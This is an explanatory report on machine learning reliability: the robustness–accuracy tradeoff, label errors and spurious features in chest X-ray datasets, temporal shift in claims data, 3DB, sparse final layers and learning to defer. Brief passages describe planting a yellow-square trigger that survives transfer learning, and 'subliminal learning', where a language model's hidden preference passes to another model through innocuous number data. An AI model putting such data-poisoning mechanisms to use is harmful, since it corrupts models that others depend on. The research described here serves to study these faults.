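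If every adversarial example were a bug, better training would eventually give developers robustness without any loss of accuracy. But if some of them exploit useful patterns, a model that ignores those patterns gets more ordinary pictures wrong, as happens in the toy task. Ilyas and colleagues did not think robustness always had to reduce accuracy. They described a similar artificial task on which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training always produces an accurate, fragile one.

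Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer saw the result as one case of an older problem, in which models rely on superficial patterns that fail when conditions change. They urged researchers to look beyond tiny pixel changes, and Engstrom and colleagues agreed that such changes are a small part of what a model should withstand. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) also takes this broader view. It attributes the tension between robustness and accuracy to shortcuts that predict well in one environment and fail in another, though it addresses changed conditions, not deliberate attacks.

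Researchers have not settled on an explanation of adversarial examples. A philosophical essay, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), accepts that the patterns are useful and not just noise from one training set. It also describes an experiment in which people picked from a list the label a computer was most likely to give an adversarial image, and did better than chance on most of the images. People may therefore see more in some of these images than the word "imperceptible" suggests. A 2025 paper is titled *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Superposition is the way a network can store more features than it has separate units.

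### Has the price come down?

Robust models are still less accurate than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The robust models came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with the same four attacks. The table gives the most robust model in each category and the average loss of standard accuracy across all the robust models in that category, compared with their ordinary matches. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with 100 classes.

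| Test | Allowed change | Standard accuracy of the most robust model | Its robust accuracy | Average loss of standard accuracy, all robust models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps of 255 per pixel | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | A small total change over the whole picture | 95.5% | 87.3% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 steps of 255 per pixel | 75.1% | 44.8% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 4 steps of 255 per pixel | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

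In 2018, with the same limit of 8 steps on CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues reached 79.6% standard and 41.9% robust accuracy. The real improvement since then is probably larger than the difference in scores, because attacks have become stronger and the older model might do worse against today's. On ImageNet, the average standard accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. The best ordinary model improved from 87.5% to 91.0% over the same years, so the gap shrank from about 25 points to 14.

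A robust model beat its matched ordinary model in only two cases, each time by about 0.4 points. The matching is rough because Bunzel could not find published scores for the exact designs of about half the models, so he used scores from related designs, which may be smaller and less accurate. When he kept only exact matches, the average loss fell to 14 points on CIFAR-100 and rose slightly on CIFAR-10. The leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024, possibly because progress has slowed or because researchers have turned to other problems and stopped submitting models.

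In his doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) trained two network designs on CIFAR-10 using a single training method with an adjustable weight on robustness. Increasing that weight raised robust accuracy and lowered standard accuracy in both designs.

The tradeoff between robustness and accuracy has lasted through years of work to remove it, so a developer choosing a robust model today should expect to lose some accuracy. But these results don't prove that the tradeoff is unavoidable for photographs. The accuracy gap could continue to close as methods improve, and a classifier with no gap may exist.

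Larger models and more training data have not solved the problem either. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked 36 advanced vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, ten times as much data reduced the attackers' success rate by 3.2%, while a model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4%. At that rate, the roughly 18,000-fold increase from the smallest dataset to the largest would help about as much as a tenfold increase in model size. Some models trained on smaller, carefully selected datasets did better than models trained on far larger ones.

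Language models also remain vulnerable to adversarial input, a problem that Robey treats alongside image classifiers.

### When robustness is worth paying for

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argued that most organizations should not train robust models. Robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training, and a company that retrains every quarter needs the extra computing each time. In an earlier survey cited in the paper, only 6 of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models. Raff and colleagues distinguish robustness, a property of the model, from security, which includes the systems and procedures around it. They argue that many attacks are unlikely or have cheaper remedies outside the model. For example, cryptographic signatures can reduce the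 risk that someone tampers with the training data.

Researchers worked out a break-even rule for making a model robust to attacks on its inputs. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy a developer gives up for robustness. The rule assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model, that attacks don't make the robust model less accurate, and that all mistakes are equally bad. The ordinary model then gets a share 1−A+pA of all inputs wrong and the robust model a share 1−A+z, so they break even when z = pA. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having, even before counting the extra cost of training.

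Assuming that robust models stop every attack overstates their benefit, and Bunzel's figures make that assumption unnecessary. The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classifies 93.6% of ordinary pictures and 75.3% of attacked ones, while the best ordinary model correctly classifies 99.5% of ordinary pictures. The robust model therefore makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 7% of its inputs are attacks. For ImageNet, the threshold is about 16%. Very few real services face attacks at such a rate.

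The result changes a great deal when some mistakes do more damage than others, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. A bank that wrongly approves an ordinary applicant's loan can often recover the money, but a fraudster may have moved it beyond the reach of the courts. If a successful attack does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, the CIFAR-10 model becomes worth using when about one input in 1,300 is an attack, and the ImageNet model when about one in 500 is. A fraud detector or a malware filter could plausibly face attacks at these rates.

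The attack rate p is also hard to know in advance, since attackers choose their targets. A model that nobody attacks in its first month may be attacked often once someone shares an alteration that works. Attacks often transfer between models, so that person may have found the alteration on a different system. An organization that calculates p from its past records could seriously underestimate it.

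Robust models may have benefits even where nobody attacks them. Tsipras and colleagues found that the pixels that most influenced an adversarially trained model's answer followed edges and other meaningful parts of the picture, while in ordinary models they looked like noise. Ilyas and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion, that as long as a model relies on patterns people cannot see, no explanation of its answers can both make sense to people and be faithful to the model. This bears directly on the Center's aim of making models understandable to non-experts. But it is an argument for interpretability, and Tsipras and colleagues called their visual evidence exploratory.

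Better performance in everyday use would be a more persuasive benefit, but the evidence for it is weak. Raff and colleagues point out that robust models are not usually more accurate on naturally varied data. Zimmerli and colleagues found that adversarially training an existing network helped it handle new changes to a picture's structure but not changes to its colours. A hospital whose new scanner produces differently tinted slides might therefore gain nothing from such training.

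The case for adversarial training is therefore weaker for the medical uses that Madry often mentioned than for fraud or malware detection. Few people have both a reason to alter a patient's scan and the access to do it, but every hospital sees new equipment and a changing mix of patients. A hospital with no specific reason to fear tampering would probably do better to spend its money testing the model on its own patients' scans.

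## How do flawed data make a model unreliable in use?

When a hospital tests a model on its own patients' scans, it is mainly looking for faults the model picked up from its training data. Those data have three common flaws. Some labels may be wrong. The sample may be unrepresentative, with a different mix of cases than in everyday use. Or the data may contain a spurious feature, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in use. Test data from the same source usually have the same flaws, so high standard accuracy is no evidence that the flaws are absent.

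### Wrong labels

At the November 2018 symposium at MIT, Sontag's example of wrong labels was a dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had released the year before. According to MIT News, people expected it to greatly improve the automated diagnosis of lung disease, until a sceptical radiologist found widespread errors in the labels. The radiologist was probably Luke Oakden-Rayner, who published a critique of the dataset on his blog in December 2017.

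The labels came from software that searched the radiologists' written reports for statements that a disease was present. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), Oakden-Rayner checked samples of the images by eye and found that the pneumonia label was 50% to 60% accurate and the emphysema label 10% to 14%. About 80% of the X-rays labelled as pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, warned that a model trained on such images may learn to detect the drain. It would then miss untreated patients, the ones a hospital most needs to find.

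If the same software labels the X-rays used for training and testing, the test cannot reveal the software's errors. Suppose the software mislabels 10% of the images in some regular way. A model that copies every mistake scores 100% on the test, while a model that reads every X-ray correctly scores 90%.

The obvious remedy is to have doctors look at the images, but this is expensive. Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* (2019) describes a compromise in which a text model labelled over 560,000 images and people reviewed about 37,000 by eye. According to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), large public collections other than the NIH's also take their labels from reports, and most labelling software assigns a diagnosis to a whole examination instead of to each image. Collections that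 experts labelled by hand often contain fewer than 1,000 images, too few to train a large model. Photograph collections have label problems too. VentureBeat's *MIT study finds systematic labeling errors in popular AI benchmark datasets* mentions an MIT finding that about 20% of ImageNet pictures contain several objects.

### How an uneven sample creates a spurious feature

Sontag's other example was gaps in hospital records, which arise when a computer system fails or a hospital changes how it reports patient data. His extreme case was a disaster in an emergency room. Because of these gaps, the patients in the records no longer resemble the patients in the hospital, even if every remaining record is correct.

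An uneven sample can also make an irrelevant detail look informative. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with pneumonia. A metal marker is visible in 450 of the 500 pneumonia images and in 50 of the 500 others, perhaps because one ward uses markers and also treats the sickest patients. The marker's presence or absence matches the diagnosis in 900 of the 1,000 images, so a model that looks only for the marker is right 90% of the time. At a new hospital, technicians use the marker on half of all patients, whether or not they have pneumonia, and the model is right only 50% of the time.

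The model could have used the lungs instead. Suppose visible signs of disease in the lungs indicate the right answer in 80% of images at both hospitals, and that the marker and the lungs are wrong independently of each other. In the training images where they disagree, the marker is right about 18 times for every 8 times the lungs are, so training for accuracy teaches the model to follow the marker every time. At the first hospital, this model is 90% accurate, compared with 80% for a model that uses the lungs. At the second, its accuracy falls to 50%, while the lung model's stays at 80%. A developer who compares test scores at the first hospital will choose the marker model, and more X-rays from that hospital won't help. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that the validation and test portions of real datasets often contain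 the same spurious patterns as the training portion.

Like the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs, the marker is useful in the training data but can stop being useful at a different hospital, even without an attacker.

### The pneumonia study

Zech and colleagues found this effect in real X-rays, using 158,323 images from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network at Indiana University. Signs of pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which are used for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department.

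The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with pneumonia than to one without. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. A neural network trained on the NIH and Mount Sinai images together had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on the Indiana images.

The same network scored 0.733 on the NIH test images alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone. The combined score was higher than both because the network could improve it by detecting which hospital an image came from. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia images, while 80% of the images without pneumonia were from the NIH. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking the images by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.861.

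The researchers also trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from. It was right on 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Removing the token would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Each hospital's scanners and image processing probably left traces throughout its images. Even within Mount Sinai, a network could separate images from the inpatient wards and the emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers noticed only after looking through the images.

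To test whether the uneven disease rates were the cause, they built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the share of cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new images from the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
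| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the rates differed, the better the model appeared to perform on data from the sites where it was trained, and the worse it performed on data from Indiana. When the rates were equal, this gap almost vanished. This is the strongest part of the study because the researchers changed only the rates, and the gap changed with them.

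The comparisons between the original datasets are less clear-cut. Performance fell significantly at the outside hospital in three of five cases, and the models trained on data from a single hospital did about as well in Indiana as at their own hospital. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, so its AUC figures are imprecise. The labels also differed, because the Mount Sinai software counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. One dataset can therefore contain all three faults, and correcting the labels would not have removed the hospital effect.

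### Newer shortcuts in clinical models

Scanner marks are easy to recognize as irrelevant once somebody finds them, but a doctor's own actions are harder to classify. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) reports on models that used only administrative data and records of what the care team did, from about 42.9 million hospitalizations. Without laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes, they came close to published results for models with the full record. An order for antibiotics predicts sepsis well because a doctor already suspects an infection. A model that relies on such orders can score highly but be of little use before a doctor suspects anything, when a warning would help most. Whether the order counts as a spurious feature therefore depends on when the hospital plans to use the prediction.

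Finding a shortcut inside a model does not show how much the shortcut matters. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) examines a model that divides a picture into small patches and uses 144 components, called attention heads, to assign weights to them. In 62% of 200 chest X-rays, one head put far more weight on the corner with the printed text than on the lungs. The model had learned this from ordinary photographs, before any training on X-rays. After full retraining on X-rays, the head still did so in 98.4% of the affected images.

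Muhumuza and Kalenzi then switched the head off in a diagnostic model. The prediction changed in 5% of images, and no more often in the affected images than in the others. Switching off three suspect heads gave a similar result. They conclude that the text signal is spread over other parts of the network, where tests of the output cannot detect it. But the result fits equally well if the head attends to the text and the diagnosis hardly depends on it. A test on X-rays from a hospital with different annotations would help distinguish these explanations.

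### Faults that survive retraining

Developers usually start with a source model, which someone else trained on a large dataset, and retrain it on a smaller dataset for their own task. This is called transfer learning. The source model's faults can survive the retraining even if the developer cleans the smaller dataset. Salman, Jain and colleagues in Madry's group tested for this problem, which they call bias transfer, in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022).

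A simple linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, shows why a model can keep an old fault after training on new data. During training, the change to each weight is proportional to the value of its input. Suppose the source model has a large weight on "yellow square present", and no picture in the new dataset contains a yellow square. That input is always zero, so the weight never changes, and the fault remains even though the new data have no faults of their own.

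The researchers first introduced a flaw deliberately by adding a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet. They trained a source model on the altered data and retrained it on various other image collections that had no squares. Then they added the square to test pictures and counted how many correct answers became wrong. Models retrained from the altered source were more sensitive to the square than models retrained from an unaltered one, even when only a small share of the source pictures had contained it.

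The fault survived whether developers retrained only the last layer of the network (fixed-feature transfer) or all of it (full-network transfer). It was weaker in full-network transfer, and most network designs other than the main one resisted it better there. When Salman and colleagues spread yellow squares evenly across all classes in the new dataset, full-network transfer removed the fault but fixed-feature transfer did not. Developers can use this remedy only after they discover what the fault is.

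The effect also occurred without planted squares. In one experiment, the source pictures of dogs always included people and the cat pictures never did. After the model was retrained on pictures of cats and dogs without people, the presence of a person still changed its answers, with either method of retraining. In another, the source data contained four old men for every old woman and four young women for every young man. The model was still more likely to judge men old after it was retrained only on pictures of women, half of them old and half young. Adding equal numbers of old and young men to the new dataset did not remove the bias when only the last layer was retrained.

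Finally, they looked for faults that nobody had planted or amplified. An ordinary ImageNet model associates yellow circles with tennis balls and a chain-like pattern with fences. They retrained it on CIFAR-10, which contains neither class, and added the two patterns to the test pictures. The model's predictions shifted heavily towards particular classes, while a model trained on CIFAR-10 alone was barely affected. The experiment is good evidence that hidden sensitivities pass from one model to another. It does not measure how much harm they do, because yellow circles seldom appear in real pictures of frogs and planes.

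Salman and colleagues thank the National Science Foundation, Open Philanthropy, the US defence research agency DARPA and the MIT–Air Force AI Accelerator, but do not mention the Center. Their work is connected to it through Madry, who supervised Salman's doctoral thesis, *Towards ML Models That We Can Deploy Confidently* (2023). The thesis covers biases that models inherit from earlier training data, so the subject was clearly part of the Madry group's work on deployment.

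Language models have related problems. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues trained open OLMo-2 models on facts, with each kind of fact always written in its own grammatical pattern. The largest model completed 94% correctly in the familiar pattern, but only 40% when the same facts came in a pattern from another subject. It still got 93% right when the researchers replaced key words with their opposites, so it evidently relied more on the pattern than on the meaning. The researchers had built this link between grammar and subject into the training data. Tests on existing models gave more mixed results. On one task, a smaller OLMo-2 fell from 85% to 48%, while Meta's Llama-4-Maverick stayed at 33%.

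Subliminal learning is an odder case. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which developers instructed a language model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal, though the data never mentioned cats. The cause is in dispute. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a retraining method that reduces computation by training only a small set of added parameters. If that is right, the choice of retraining method matters here, as it did for the yellow square.

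### Predictions that go out of date

A dataset that is accurate and representative when a hospital collects it can later stop being so. The University of Michigan's hospital had to switch off a sepsis alert in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed its mix of patients and the model was raising false alarms. To find out how common such changes are, *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) examined the records of more than 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The study tried to predict 242 outcomes, such as a diagnosis, an abnormal laboratory result or a procedure, within the next three months. Repeating this for the years 2015 to 2020 gave 1,010 prediction tasks.

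For each task they trained one model on the previous year's data and another on the current year's, and compared both on the current year's patients:

shift = AUC of the current model − AUC of the previous model, both measured on current data

The researchers counted a task as shifted if a newly trained model outscored the old one on the same year's data by a statistically significant margin larger than 0.01. Many earlier studies instead compared the old model's score with its own score from the year before, which can signal a shift when retraining wouldn't help or miss one when it would. For one blood-clotting test, the 2017 model did worse in 2018 than in 2017, but a new model did no better. For colonoscopies, the 2019 model scored higher in 2020 than in 2019, but a model trained on 2020 data scored much higher still. The older method missed 61 of the shifts that the new one found.

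Of the 1,010 tasks, 98 (9.7%) had shifted for patients as a whole, 62 of them in 2020. In 93.0% of tasks, at least one group of patients was affected. The higher figure is easy to overinterpret, because the researchers used an algorithm to search for the patients on whom the old model did worst, and a difference of 0.01 is small. It means that in nearly every task an old model is somewhat out of date for some group of patients, but it gives little indication of how large those groups are.

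The case studies by Ji and colleagues are more useful to a hospital than the totals because the causes were so ordinary. Around 2018, laboratories changed the formula for estimating kidney function and recorded the result under a new code. A model trained in 2017 could correctly predict poor kidney function and still be marked wrong because the result was under the new code. Merging the six codes for kidney function into one removed the shift, and the old and new models then both had an AUC of about 0.91. In 2019 Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, stopped covering inpatient consultations. Among patients with congestive heart failure, the share who had one within three months fell from 7.5% to 1.8%, so the diagnosis no longer predicted consultations. Here the relation between patient and outcome had changed, and the researchers found no repair that works without new data.

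They could detect shifts only afterwards, once the outcomes were known. Hospitals can monitor a model's inputs instead. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes how Clalit Health Services in Israel did so for a deployed model that predicts which chronic patients will need hospital care. In mid-2023 the monitoring detected a change in the values of one blood test, and staff traced it to a new testing kit introduced that March. The case shows that monitoring can catch a change, but it does not show that this change made the predictions worse. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) tries to prepare for changes by training for the worst case within a chosen range of possible futures, the approach Madry recommended for adversarial examples.

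MIT CSAIL lists Ji under the Center, but Ji and colleagues credit the insurer Independence Blue Cross for the data and funding and do not mention the Center. As with bias transfer, nothing on record shows that the Center produced the study.

### Data bias and fairness

Reliability and fairness researchers both talk about biased data, but reliability researchers mean patterns that will stop working when conditions change, while fairness researchers worry that a system treats some groups of people worse than others without good reason.

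Unreliable models often also fail particular groups of patients. In *MIMM-X* (2025), researchers trained models to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, using data in which they had tied the diagnosis to the patient's sex and age. When they reversed the link in the test data, the scores of most of the methods they compared fell to about 50%.

Unreliability and unfairness can also occur separately. Zech's network relied on which hospital had taken the picture, which is a reliability fault even if no group of patients fares worse than another. A pattern can also hold wherever the model is used and still be unfair. Laboratory reports of the kidney test showed two values, one for African Americans and one for everyone else, whatever the patient's own race. Merging the codes made predictions stable but did not settle the fairness question of whether laboratories should adjust for race at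 all.

Madry drew on both concerns when he told MIT about a tool for screening job applicants. He said the tool's best predictors of performance were being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school. He named neither the tool nor his source, and OnLabor's *What's the deal with algorithmic discrimination* repeats it without naming the tool, so the story is best treated as a second-hand illustration. Researchers quoted by Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) describe a better-documented version of the problem, in which hiring models are trained on each firm's current employees, who probably weren't very diverse.

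If the story is true, a reliability researcher would ask whether Jareds also do well at other companies. They probably don't, which would make the tool a bad predictor. But if they do well because managers there favour the same kind of man, the tool would pass every reliability test and still reject good applicants. Only someone who asked whether the managers' ratings were fair would notice the problem.

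## What did the Center's researchers offer people who must decide whether to trust a model?

A doctor who uses a diagnostic model rarely sees its training data, so she cannot check for the faults described in the previous section. Someone else has to find them, or the hospital has to divide the work between doctor and model to limit the harm from those faults. Members of the Center worked on both approaches. Madry's group built tools for finding a model's failures and inspecting how it reaches its answers, and Sontag's group trained models to pass some cases to a person. The papers that introduced these methods do not credit the Center, but Madry led it, and MIT CSAIL lists Hussein Mozannar, a student in Sontag's group, under it.

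### Searching for failures in simulated scenes

Suppose a classifier fails to recognize a mug in a photograph. The cause could be the angle, the background or the lighting, and to find out which, a developer needs pictures that differ in only one respect. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021), in *3DB*, presented software that makes such pictures with 3D graphics. The team came from MIT and from Microsoft Research, which was also funding robustness research at MIT. A test has five steps:

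1. The user collects 3D models of objects that the classifier should recognize and backgrounds to put them in.
2. The user chooses what may vary, such as the object's angle, distance or surface. The software has more than ten of these "controls", and users can write others.
3. The software renders scenes that combine the controls, following a search rule that the user picks, such as trying every combination on a grid.
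4. The user loads the classifier, which labels every picture.
5. A dashboard displays the scenes that caused mistakes, the accuracy on each object and the trends across all of them.

Leclerc and colleagues tested ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier with 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet, using 3D models of 16 kinds of object. Its accuracy was five times lower against a grey pier than against a factory yard. They then placed a coffee mug in 408 settings. Mugs are usually found indoors, but the classifier did best against skies, fields and mountains and worst against indoor and city scenes, probably because busy backgrounds contain more distractions. When the mug stood on a pavement, the classifier's second most common answer was "traffic light", although the scene had no traffic light.

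Some failures appeared only when two changes coincided. The classifier was generally very good at recognizing an orange at double size but failed in one well-lit mountain scene. A developer who varied size and background separately would have missed this failure.

The controls also let the researchers test explanations. When they covered eight objects in seven kinds of animal skin, accuracy fell by 90–95% on pictures the classifier had got right before, and its answers usually matched the skin better than the shape. The classifier also did worse when the inside of the mug was visible. The researchers suspected that it relied on seeing coffee, since mugs in the ImageNet photographs usually contain some, so they wrote a control that fills the mug with mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The classifier's answer stayed the same for every liquid from only 20.7% of the viewpoints. It was most likely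 to answer "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee, and adding water made "bucket" more likely. One researcher went from the idea to the result in less than a day.

However, even at an easy angle on a white background, the classifier recognized the simulated mug only 13.4% of the time, compared with 42% for ImageNet's photographs of mugs. It recognized the simulated bowl 17.5% of the time, compared with 84% for photographs of bowls. Some of the sensitivity to liquids may therefore come from a 3D model that does not look enough like a mug.

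The team addressed part of this concern by checking its simulations against real photographs. They built a digital copy of a real room and chose ten simulated scenes for each of several objects, five that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong. They then recreated each scene in the room, using a phone app to line up the objects, and photographed it. In 85% of cases, the classifier got both the simulated scene and the photograph right or got both wrong. If its results in simulation were unrelated to its results on photographs, the two would have agreed about half the time, so this is good evidence that most of the failures were real. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer and a drill, whose reflections are hard to simulate.

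The check covered one room and one classifier. The software also finds failures only among the changes a user thinks to try, and it needs 3D models of the objects. It would be much more useful to a company that makes warehouse robots than to a hospital whose model reads X-rays or insurance claims.

### Making the last step of a network readable

A different approach is to change the model so that people can read part of its reasoning. In most deep networks, the earlier layers turn the input into a list of numbers called deep features, and the final layer scores each label by multiplying every feature by a weight and adding up the results. Anyone could read a sum with ten terms, but the ImageNet network that Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) studied in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* uses 2,048 features to score each of 1,000 labels, which takes about two million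 weights.

They left the features alone and refitted the final layer so that most of its weights became exactly zero. The method, called the elastic net, adds a penalty for large weights to the prediction error. In its simplest form it minimizes

prediction error + λ × ( (1 − α)/2 × sum of squared weights + α × sum of absolute weights )

The last term penalizes each weight in proportion to its size, so a weight stays at zero unless its feature reduces the error by more than the penalty. A larger λ produces more zeros, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two penalties. Wong and colleagues fitted layers with different values of λ and, among those whose accuracy was within 5% of the best, kept the one with the fewest nonzero weights. For ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per label were enough to meet that threshold.

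The table compares the ordinary final layer with the sparse one, first using all their features and then using only those with the largest weights (ten for the image tasks, five for the text tasks).

| Task | Ordinary layer, all features | Sparse layer, all features | Ordinary layer, top features only | Sparse layer, top features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 74.0% | 72.2% | 58.5% | 69.8% |
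| Photographs of ten kinds of place | 83.3% | 77.4% | 83.6% | 77.4% |
| Positive or negative sentences | 91.5% | 90.4% | 53.1% | 90.4% |
| Toxic comments | 83.3% | 82.5% | 55.4% | 82.3% |
| Insulting comments | 72.7% | 77.1% | 50.0% | 75.8% |

The sparse layer usually lowered accuracy by one or two points, though the drop was six points on the photographs of places, and accuracy rose by four on insults. The last two columns matter more to people who receive explanations. Wong and colleagues point out that the credit industry explains decisions by naming a model's most important features. In their sentence classifier, the ordinary layer's top five features alone did hardly better than chance, while the model was 91.3% accurate using only the remaining features. A customer told the top five reasons for such a model's decision would have learned almost nothing about it. With the sparse layer,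 the top five features accounted for all of the model's accuracy.

To test whether this helps people, the researchers recruited untrained workers through Amazon's online marketplace. Each worker saw pictures representing five of the features that a model used to recognize a label, along with the features' weights, but not the label itself. The worker then chose which of three photographs fitted best. An answer was correct if the model also gave that photograph the highest score for the label. Over 1,000 tasks, workers were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the ordinary one. Guessing would give 33.3%.

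This is the group's most direct evidence that people with no training can understand something about a network, but the result is modest. The workers were wrong more than a third of the time, and they were asked to predict what the model would choose, not to judge whether it was right. The feature pictures in the main part of the paper also come from an adversarially trained network, because those from ordinary networks are often hard to make out. That network's accuracy on ImageNet was 61.2% before the researchers simplified its last layer, so a developer who wants equally clear pictures may have to give up much more than two points of accuracy.

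The sparse layers were more convincing as a tool for developers. Other researchers had retrained a language model for detecting toxic comments because it treated words for religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity. Wong and colleagues looked at the words that the features left in its sparse layer responded to, and found that the retrained model now treated identity words as evidence that a comment was harmless. When they added "christianity" to the end of toxic comments, the sparse model changed its answer to "non-toxic" 74.4% of the time. The ordinary version did so 62.2% of the time, so the simplification did not create the fault.

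The method also helped with individual mistakes. Setting a single feature to zero corrected more than 30% of the sparse model's errors on ImageNet. Workers who saw those pictures agreed about 70% of the time that the pattern behind the mistake was present, compared with 17% for a random feature. Developers can use such findings to choose new training pictures.

But the sparse layer simplifies only the last step. The features still come from many layers that nobody can interpret, so users need other tools to work out what each feature responds to, and those tools can fail. In his research statement, *The Reliability Stack for Machine Learning*, Wong describes a later study of popular tools that work by switching parts of the input on and off. On models that react badly to missing parts, the tools' explanations were no better than random ones. LIME, one of the two tools that Wong and colleagues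 used to interpret their features, works this way.

### Letting the model hand over difficult cases

Both of these methods help someone who has time to study a model before using it, but a doctor seeing a patient has to deal with one prediction at a time. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proposed letting the system decide which cases to answer and which to pass to the doctor. Their approach, called learning to defer, trains a classifier together with a rule for handing cases over.

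The quantity to minimize is the number of mistakes that the classifier and the person make between them:

L(h, r) = average of { 1(h(x) ≠ y) · 1(r(x) = 0) + 1(m ≠ y) · 1(r(x) = 1) }

Here x is the case, y the correct label, h(x) the classifier's answer and m the person's. The rule r(x) is 0 if the classifier keeps the case and 1 if the case goes to the person. The expression 1(...) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Only the mistakes of whoever decides the case therefore count.

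Suppose that half of a hospital's cases are hard. The model errs on 10% of the easy cases and 40% of the hard ones, while a doctor errs on 20% of both. In 1,000 cases they would make the following numbers of mistakes:

| Who decides | Mistakes in 500 easy cases | Mistakes in 500 hard cases | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 50 | 200 | 25% |
| Doctor alone | 100 | 100 | 20% |
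| Model on easy cases, doctor on hard ones | 50 | 100 | 15% |

The model is worse than the doctor overall, but using it still reduces the number of mistakes and halves her workload. If her time is expensive, the hospital can add a penalty for each case she receives, measured in percentage points of error. Handing over the hard cases stays worthwhile as long as the penalty is below 20 points.

A training algorithm cannot easily minimize L, because the number of mistakes changes in jumps while the model's parameters change gradually. Mozannar and Sontag replaced L with a smooth substitute that needs only one extra output in the network, for "defer". Training always rewards a high probability for the correct label. If the person labelled that example correctly, it also rewards a high probability for "defer". They proved that with enough data and a flexible enough network, this leads to the best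 possible rule, which is to hand over a case whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the classifier.

If every case in the hospital example has two possible labels and the model's error rates are the best anyone could achieve from the scan, then in a hard case the more likely label has a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4. The doctor has a 0.8 chance of being right. Training pushes the network's three outputs towards these numbers divided by their sum, 1.8, which gives 0.33 and 0.22 for the labels and 0.44 for "defer". "Defer" is the largest, so the doctor gets the case. In an easy case the numbers are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, and the outputs are 0.50, 0.06 and 0.44, so the model keeps it.

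A simpler method is to train the classifier alone, estimate how often the person is right, and let whichever is more confident decide. Mozannar and Sontag argue that this wastes the classifier's capacity on cases it will never decide. On 200 artificial problems with very simple classifiers, their method was 6.4 points more accurate than the simpler one when they set the classifier to ignore examples the expert got right, and equally accurate at the other settings they tried. With larger networks, the advantage was small unless data were scarce. On CIFAR-10 it averaged about one point, but with only 2,000 training images their method reached 70.1% and the simpler one 62.3%.

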